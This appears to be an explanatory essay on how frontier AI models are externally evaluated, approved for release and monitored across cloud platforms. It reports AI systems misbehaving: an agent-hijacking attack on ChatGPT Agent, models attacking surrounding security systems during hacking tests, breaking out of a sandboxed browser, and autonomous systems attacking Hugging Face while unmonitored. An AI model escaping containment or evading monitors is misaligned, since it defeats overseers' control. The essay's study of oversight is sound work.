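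In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An evaluator that tested each part alone could easily have agreed with the engineers. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

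UK AISI had unusually deep access in the same period. OpenAI gave it models trained without refusals, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off individual safeguards. UK AISI could therefore look for a flaw in one layer without first defeating the others, which saves a lot of time when a test lasts only weeks. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

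A review of a company's reasoning may involve no testing. METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate.

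METR also reached a mixed conclusion in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Attacking a model would not expose that kind of mistake, but neither review is evidence that Fable 5's classifiers work.

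### From the finished model to the inside of the company

Until recently, evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model doesn't reveal those procedures. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Apollo's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose long before the stage of development at which such tests take place.

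Apollo is an evaluation organisation and stood to gain from deeper access, but its argument is sound for models that misbehave on their own. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because attackers face the finished product with its classifiers attached, and testers should attack the same product. The results of such tests go out of date, however. Anthropic has retrained its cyber and biology classifiers since Fable 5's launch, so customers now use different safeguards from those the pre-launch testers attacked.

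In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. That autumn, both companies also signed agreements with evaluators.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
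| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, beginning with how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions; employees' statements need its confirmation or independent proof |
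| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model; records of training, tests and monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
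| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internal activity | Goodfire publishes some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement is broader than OpenAI's because its evaluators use internal tools much as staff do, whereas OpenAI sets a scope for each project. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to agree and also approves which Transluce staff may take part. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

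Critics focused on assessors' limited access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to speak to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Von Arx argued that evaluators learn from employees what their evaluations are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet approved, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

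Even an approved conversation may not lead to a published finding. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company block publication of unflattering testimony that Apollo can't verify independently.

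### Veto, redaction and delay

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports in the new arrangement. Anthropic had kept a veto over the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but didn't use it and requested no redactions. A developer with a right to redact can still remove much of what makes a report useful.

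The first results from inside Anthropic appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

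Cotra (2026), who helped to write METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. Cotra says evaluators should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, because a bare verdict of "low risk" doesn't show whether the evaluator was careful. With that evidence, outsiders could judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one.

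OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is stricter because it covers a whole subject. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them.

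OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is one of seven principles for assessors described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is clearly right for a jailbreak, because publishing one that still works gives it to attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding about poor management, where it mostly spares the company embarrassment. A short fixed deadline, with exceptions only for weaknesses that people could exploit, would cover both cases.

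Most of this embedded work concerns models that misbehave during training or internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists no assessor whose main job is to test whether customers can get past the classifiers, though Anthropic's agreement with the consulting company Accenture does cover safeguards. For a bundled release, then, the evaluators with the deepest access mostly do not test the safeguards meant to keep customers from getting dangerous answers.

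### Payment and dependence

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. Accenture is too large to need one customer's evaluation fees, but the managers responsible for the contract may still want Anthropic to renew it.

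Other evaluators avoid fees. Donations fund METR, though AI companies have given it access to models and free usage. Transluce takes no payment for its six weeks at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to a news report relayed by Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work because OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience.

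An evaluator that takes no money from a company still isn't independent if it needs the company's permission to work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It contested few of the redactions they requested and dropped some unflattering claims. Readers got less information as a result, and they know this only because METR disclosed it. But an evaluator that published everything at the first opportunity might lose its access and have nothing to report the next year.

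Social ties can have the same effect. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR were held to the independence rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company, for instance, would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

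The objection about friendships is weaker than the one about staff and authority, because few people can evaluate these models and many of them know each other, so strict rules could leave hardly anyone to do the work. METR's published reviews have also criticised Anthropic's evidence, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise as well as independence, and rules out evaluators who hold its equity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

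Financial auditors have had the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. AI evaluators have no such board. But companies still pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless.

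AI evaluators have less power over developers than financial auditors have over the companies they audit. A company listed in the United States has to file audited accounts each year, and it faces serious consequences if its auditor refuses to give a clean opinion. METR or Transluce can write a critical report, but the developer can still release the model.

### When an evaluator misses something

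Suppose an outside firm spends two weeks attacking a classifier and finds nothing serious. A month later, someone breaks into a hospital's network using a jailbreak the firm missed. The hospital wants to know whether the firm shares the blame.

Developers say that they remain responsible. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" but help make it easier to verify. Evaluators add their own disclaimers. Transluce warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of transparency and oversight, and METR lists what Anthropic prevented it from showing. These disclaimers help a careful reader see what the evaluator did not examine, but they are less useful to the hospital because it probably never read them.

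The case for making evaluators liable is that other people rely on their work. A developer can cite a clean test result when it launches a model, and customers, insurers and officials may be less careful as a result. If evaluators face no penalty for sloppy tests, a developer can shop around for an undemanding one. The threat of a lawsuit would give evaluators a reason to turn down jobs with too little time or access, and give their insurers a reason to check how they work.

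The usual reply is that evaluators who can't stop a release shouldn't be blamed for it. The developer decides how long testing lasts, which safeguards they can test, and whether to release. A small nonprofit also couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe. Liability might drive the best evaluators out of the field and lead the rest to hedge their reports so heavily that readers learn nothing from them.

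A tester that can't stop a release may still share the blame for harm, because its warning may lead the developer to repair the flaw. The Shapley value can be used to divide the blame in a simplified case with only a developer and a tester that has no veto. If the developer could have found the flaw alone, the tester adds nothing to their joint power to prevent the harm, and its share of the blame is zero. If the developer could have repaired the flaw only after a warning that only this tester could give, both were necessary and each gets half.

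An evaluator that is half to blame for a failure need not pay half the damages. A tester that searched competently and found nothing has done what it promised, and nobody can promise to find every jailbreak. It would be fairer to hold evaluators liable for the honesty and care of their own statements, which they control. An evaluator that claimed to have run tests it never ran, or hid a financial interest in the developer, should be liable to people who relied on its report. One that disclosed that it had only two weeks to test and was refused access it requested should not have to pay if the time limit led it to miss a flaw.

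New York's highest court set a similar limit on accountants' liability in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). It refused to let a lender misled by a careless audit recover from the accountants, because liability for simple carelessness could have exposed them to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. It did allow a claim for fraud. American states have since differed over how far an auditor's duty extends, so the case offers only one possible rule for AI evaluators.

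Evaluators also need legal protection, because trying to jailbreak a model may break the developer's terms of use, and publishing the result may lead to a lawsuit over confidential information. A legal safe harbour could protect people who test in good faith, report what they find and give the developer a reasonable time to fix it. If evaluators are to be liable for hiding a serious finding, they also need a legal right to disclose it.

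### California's two bills

Two California bills deal with who may act as an evaluator. Lehane (2026) reports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that both had passed the legislature by September 9, 2026 and were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would set registration, independence, transparency and accountability requirements for AI auditors. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support for both bills, though OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

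Designation under SB 813 would make it harder for a developer to choose an unqualified friend as its evaluator. But it could also make a favourable assessment more valuable, which would increase the pressure on evaluators to give one. If a court or an insurer treated a designated body's approval as proof of reasonable care, a careless assessor could weaken the hospital's claim against the developer without owing the hospital anything.

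AB 1405 addresses the other side of that problem, because an auditor on a public register can lose its standing. Disciplining an auditor for concealing a conflict of interest doesn't require proof that the conflict caused a particular break-in. But Lehane doesn't describe either bill as giving evaluators the power to block a model's release. Unless some other law gives a regulator that power, a registered auditor with serious objections would still have to persuade the developer to hold the model back.

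## How the decision to release is made

Somebody inside the developer has to approve a release, though outside evaluators can criticise it. Most leading developers now publish a framework describing how they decide, partly because some laws require one. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

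OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds. A "High" model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a "Critical" model opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

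A break-in at one hospital falls far short of that, so OpenAI could follow its framework exactly and still release a model that later helps with one. OpenAI's safeguards are also meant to prevent lesser harms, but the formal approval concerns only the largest ones.

The process starts with capability tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. A test score alone isn't decisive. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In an expert-led assessment, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

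Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimates the residual risk once all the layers are in place. For each safeguard, OpenAI is supposed to choose a metric and the level it must reach.

The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it. This is close to Thompson's advice to appoint particular people in advance.

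OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI has to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28. On September 1 it rated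 its Astra model Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

In that announcement, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards must "robustly prevent" serious misuse, and gave the 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreak tests as evidence. Readers can see that OpenAI went through the steps, but because it didn't say what rate Astra had needed to reach, they can't tell whether 80% would also have passed.

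They also can't be sure who prepares the evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Either way, the Safety Advisory Group depends on the staff who write its reports, and its members are busy executives who are poorly placed to notice what those reports leave out.

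### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set fixed rules. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

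Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument at the same time, and then nobody pauses. Anthropic partly meets this objection by promising to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

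Some people felt misled by the change. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had described the earlier policy as an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it.

Anthropic now explains in Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits of its deployed models justify the risks. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, on eight numbered claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If they do have it, Anthropic thinks its precautions are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The overall conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

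According to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released the model with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cyber evaluations. It assessed cybersecurity separately from the risks it evaluates under the policy, although hacking is one of the main reasons it sells the model under two names.

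Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision on releases together with the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post in 2024. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, is something of an outside check. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust has been able since April to request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and must be briefed regularly. Those powers cover the review of the evidence but don't include a vote on the release.

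Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Early-warning tests are meant to show when a model is approaching one. When a model reaches a level, staff prepare a safety case, and Google DeepMind generally releases the model only after the appropriate internal governance body finds the case adequate. An earlier version of the framework listed several bodies that might review the case, including the company's AGI Safety Council. It is harder to say who would be accountable for a flawed safety case at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

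### A safety case for a cyber release

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Operators had to explain why their own platforms were safe, which takes more thought than completing a regulator's checklist. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases as one way to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

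A safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims that are easier to test, each supported by evidence. A good case also lists its defeaters, the discoveries that would make the argument fail. A defeater can show that a claim is false, as a working jailbreak would, or only that the evidence for it is unreliable. OpenAI's worry about ExploitBench was of the second kind, because a perfect score is weak evidence if the model has already seen the answers.

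Suppose OpenAI wanted to argue that public users of Astra gain no serious cyber uplift. "Uplift" means help beyond what the user could get elsewhere. OpenAI's September announcement offers a definition of "serious": help with developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or with carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. A short version of the case might look like this.

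| Sub-claim | Layer | Evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra itself refuses most requests for serious help | Refusal training | It refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests | A new kind of jailbreak, or many cheap attempts |
| Classifiers block most of the harmful answers that Astra would otherwise give | Classifiers | With ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks calling for a proof-of-concept exploit | A jailbreak that works on the model and the classifiers, or an attack split into harmless-looking pieces |
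| Members of the public can't get the version with fewer safeguards | Access rules | Identity checks and physical security keys | A stolen login, or a supplier's employee who shares access |
| OpenAI stops the remaining misuse before it does serious damage | Monitoring | A round-the-clock programme that responds to new jailbreaks | An attack that is over before anyone reviews the flag |
| The tests would have exposed any serious weakness | External evaluators | Outside testers attacked the safeguards | A universal jailbreak found after release, or a change to the safeguards since the tests |

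The table makes weak evidence easier to see. The fourth row describes something OpenAI does but gives no result. To support the sub-claim, OpenAI could hire people to misuse Astra without warning its reviewers, then report how many the reviewers caught and how quickly.

The result in the second row measures the refusals and classifiers together, but the sub-claim is only about requests that the model fails to refuse. Those requests are likely to be the hardest for a classifier too. Suppose the classifiers miss 5% of all attacks but 30% of those that get past the model. Multiplying the overall miss rates would put the share of attacks that get past both layers at 0.085 × 0.05, or about 0.4%. The true share would be 0.085 × 0.30, or about 2.6%, which is six times as high. To test the sub-claim, OpenAI would have to run the classifiers on prompts that the model had already failed to refuse.

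The case also needs a test of the whole stack, and proof that each layer is running wherever the claim applies. According to Constantin, OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident because the company had underestimated the model. Even accurate evidence that the monitor works well would therefore have been irrelevant.

The top claim also doesn't cover a thief who copies the model, a vetted user who turns to crime, or damage that Astra does on its own initiative. OpenAI treats the last as a separate danger and requires separate evidence for it. In one evaluation, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging about Astra's own behaviour, but it doesn't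 show whether Astra would help a criminal who asked.

Safety cases can also go badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared and approved the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a formality. A developer with a launch date may be tempted to do the same. The review also named individuals it held responsible, which was possible partly because the safety case left a record of who had prepared and approved what.

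### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI moved towards safety cases after the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that it could make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

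OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the safeguards for each stage of a model's life. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account, describes three stages. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet. It then lets staff use the model for ordinary work, and finally offers it to customers. Before each move to the next stage, a safety review examines both the model and the safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

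The argument has to change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm by itself. When staff use the model, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so containment provides much less protection. Once customers have the model, OpenAI also has to deal with people trying to misuse it, and it adds outside testing and looks for misuse that spans several accounts.

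Reviewing a release in stages is better than making a single decision just before launch, partly because OpenAI can learn from the middle stage, staff use, by reviewing the alarms from it before releasing the model. But according to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group only "may" check the decision at each stage, and the board committee oversees the process. The reviews give OpenAI more chances to stop a release, but it still decides whether to do so.

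### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published grades for the frameworks of 12 companies, based on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored only 52%.

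The study found OpenAI only partly committed to its deployment measures, and the wording of the Preparedness Framework supports this. OpenAI lists "potential claims" that a Safeguards Report might include and gives examples of safeguards in an appendix, but warns readers not to treat them as "a definitive checklist". Releasing a High model without one of the listed safeguards therefore wouldn't break any promise.

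The grades measure what companies wrote, so a company could score well with a document that its engineers ignore. Some of the texts have also changed since they were graded, and Anthropic's has changed completely. Still, outsiders can use a written commitment to challenge a developer after a failure, so a vague one is a weakness even if the developer's safeguards are good.

Developers reply that fixed lists of safeguards go out of date. Anthropic explains that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough, so it asks for a strong argument instead. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, said in a briefing that the company's requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Recent history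 supports the developers, since a list drawn up in 2023 would probably have left out detectors that read a model's activations, and a company that kept to it might have spent its money on weaker protection.

Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility means one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, but until they do, each company judges its own.

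However, a developer can commit to a result without committing to a method. Anthropic already does this in one place, by promising classifiers "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers. Its engineers can replace the whole design, but a weaker replacement would break the promise. OpenAI could do the same by publishing the level each safeguard has to reach, which it already has to choose under its framework. Publishing the level might help attackers a little, because they would know how many attempts to expect. It would help outsiders much more, because they could compare the level with the test results.

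### Staff who doubt the release

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

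OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That last point is right, since a model used by staff has access to the company's own systems. But it is a reason to review internal use more strictly, and it doesn't make a public release any safer.

The report doesn't establish how many employees share these doubts, or whether they include the people who prepare the evidence for a release. It still deserves attention because employees see test results that the companies don't publish. Employees at OpenAI can request a summary of the results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, and can raise concerns about how the company applies its framework. Anthropic has a channel for reporting possible breaches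 of its policy and prohibits retaliation.

An engineer who thinks the company followed every step and still made the wrong decision is in a harder position. At Anthropic, the engineer may have no breach to report. At OpenAI, the engineer can object, but the chief executive can disagree and release the model anyway.

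## Cloud sellers, business customers and open weights

The developer that approves a release often isn't the company that delivers the model. Many businesses buy Claude or GPT models from the cloud provider that already stores their data, then build them into products for their own customers. Each company takes over part of the bundle, and the person using the final product may not know who, if anyone, is checking the conversation.

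### One model on three clouds

Anthropic classes its Fable and Mythos models as Covered Models, which are subject to special rules on retention, review and access. It says these rules "follow the model" onto every platform that sells it. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, repeated this condition when it began selling Fable 5.1. Who carries out the rules depends on the platform, as the table shows for Fable 5.

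| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the model | Amazon | Google | Anthropic |
| Who keeps the logs | Amazon | Google | Anthropic |
| Does Anthropic get the conversations? | No | Yes; the customer must agree to share them | Yes |
| Whose staff may read flagged conversations | Amazon's | Google's, and possibly Anthropic's | Anthropic's |

Anthropic's blocking classifiers apply on all three platforms. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* warns that the model refuses much more often than earlier Claude models, and advises customers to write their software to handle refusals as a normal outcome. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon doesn't share customers' content with Anthropic, so on Bedrock the classifiers must run on Amazon's side. Bedrock returns an error unless customers permit review by Amazon's staff. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*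 says that Amazon automatically searches all the retained Fable 5 traffic, and that its staff may read what a classifier has flagged. Amazon runs this review, but Anthropic decides which customers may skip the retention it depends on.

At launch in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let Amazon share their data with Anthropic. Amazon now describes that setting as legacy and no longer uses it. The change suits banks and hospitals, but Anthropic can't retrain its classifier against a jailbreak that only Amazon has seen. Amazon could describe the jailbreak to Anthropic without sharing the conversation, but its documentation on abuse detection doesn't mention doing this.

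Google's arrangement is better for catching misuse. Google Cloud logs every Fable and Mythos conversation, and both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs. Detectors from two companies are less likely to miss the same misuse than two detectors from one company. The drawback is that a second company gets the customer's data. Google applies the same logging to Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions only when a customer uses them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Customers in that program get looser classifiers, so closer monitoring in return seems fair.

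Google is less strict with one of its own products, a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon. By default, its staff don't read the logs of customers that have signed a master agreement with Google Cloud. Those customers are probably large and well known, but someone who stole a customer's login would get the same privacy.

Amazon and Google also keep different records for OpenAI's models. Amazon keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, while Google keeps every prompt and response for GPT Astra and Sol. If an attacker gets a hacking tool out of an OpenAI model without setting off a classifier, investigators might still find the conversation on Google Cloud, but Amazon Bedrock would have no record of it.

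Microsoft mostly provides the storefront, login and billing for Claude on Foundry. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service and runs its most capable models only on its own infrastructure. This arrangement is unusual for Foundry. When Microsoft hosts other developers' models as a ready-made service, it processes the prompts itself and doesn't share them with the developer.

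Both Anthropic and Amazon can suspend a customer who uses Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic sells Claude there, and the contract lets it suspend anyone who breaks its rules. Amazon can suspend access after emailing questions to the address on the account, so a business could lose the model because nobody reads that inbox. Anthropic doesn't see Bedrock conversations, so it usually couldn't act on misuse until Amazon reported it. A customer suspended by Amazon could try Google Cloud, and would probably get access unless Amazon had warned Google.

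Anthropic has much more power over the model as a whole. On June 12, three days after launch, it asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing the government's export controls (InfoQ, 2026).

Despite this control, Anthropic tells customers in its service terms that it is not responsible for Amazon's or Google's platforms. That is reasonable for a power failure at a data centre, but less convincing for monitoring, because Anthropic makes the monitoring a condition of selling the model. If Amazon's reviewers left a flag unread for two weeks while someone attacked a hospital's network, Amazon would be at fault, but Anthropic should still have to explain how it checks that the reviews happen, because it chose to rely on Amazon.

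### What the business takes on

An online pharmacy might use Bedrock to build an agent on Fable 5 that tidies its customer database. The pharmacy would choose the agent's tools, what the agent's login can do in the database, and which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic and Amazon would have no part in those decisions and might never learn of them.

AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's terms of August 2025, which leave the customer to judge whether the model's output suits its purpose and where a person should review it. The customer must warn its users to check factual claims, and must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about its identity and its use of the service. If one of the customer's users breaks the rules, Anthropic may suspend the customer and owes nothing for the lost business. The customer therefore has good reason to know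 who its users are and to watch for misuse itself.

Some of these duties follow from gaps in what the cloud offers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* excluded Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry from automatic fallback, so customers there have to set it up in their own software. The pharmacy may then decide which model finishes a half-done job with the same database login, and if it tested only Fable 5, part of its agent is untested.

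Anthropic also recommends that Foundry customers log their own activity on at least a 30-day rolling basis. This is equally good advice for customers on other clouds, because a cloud provider's log may show which command the model wrote, but only the pharmacy's records can show who approved it and what it did to the database.

### Who authorises a deletion

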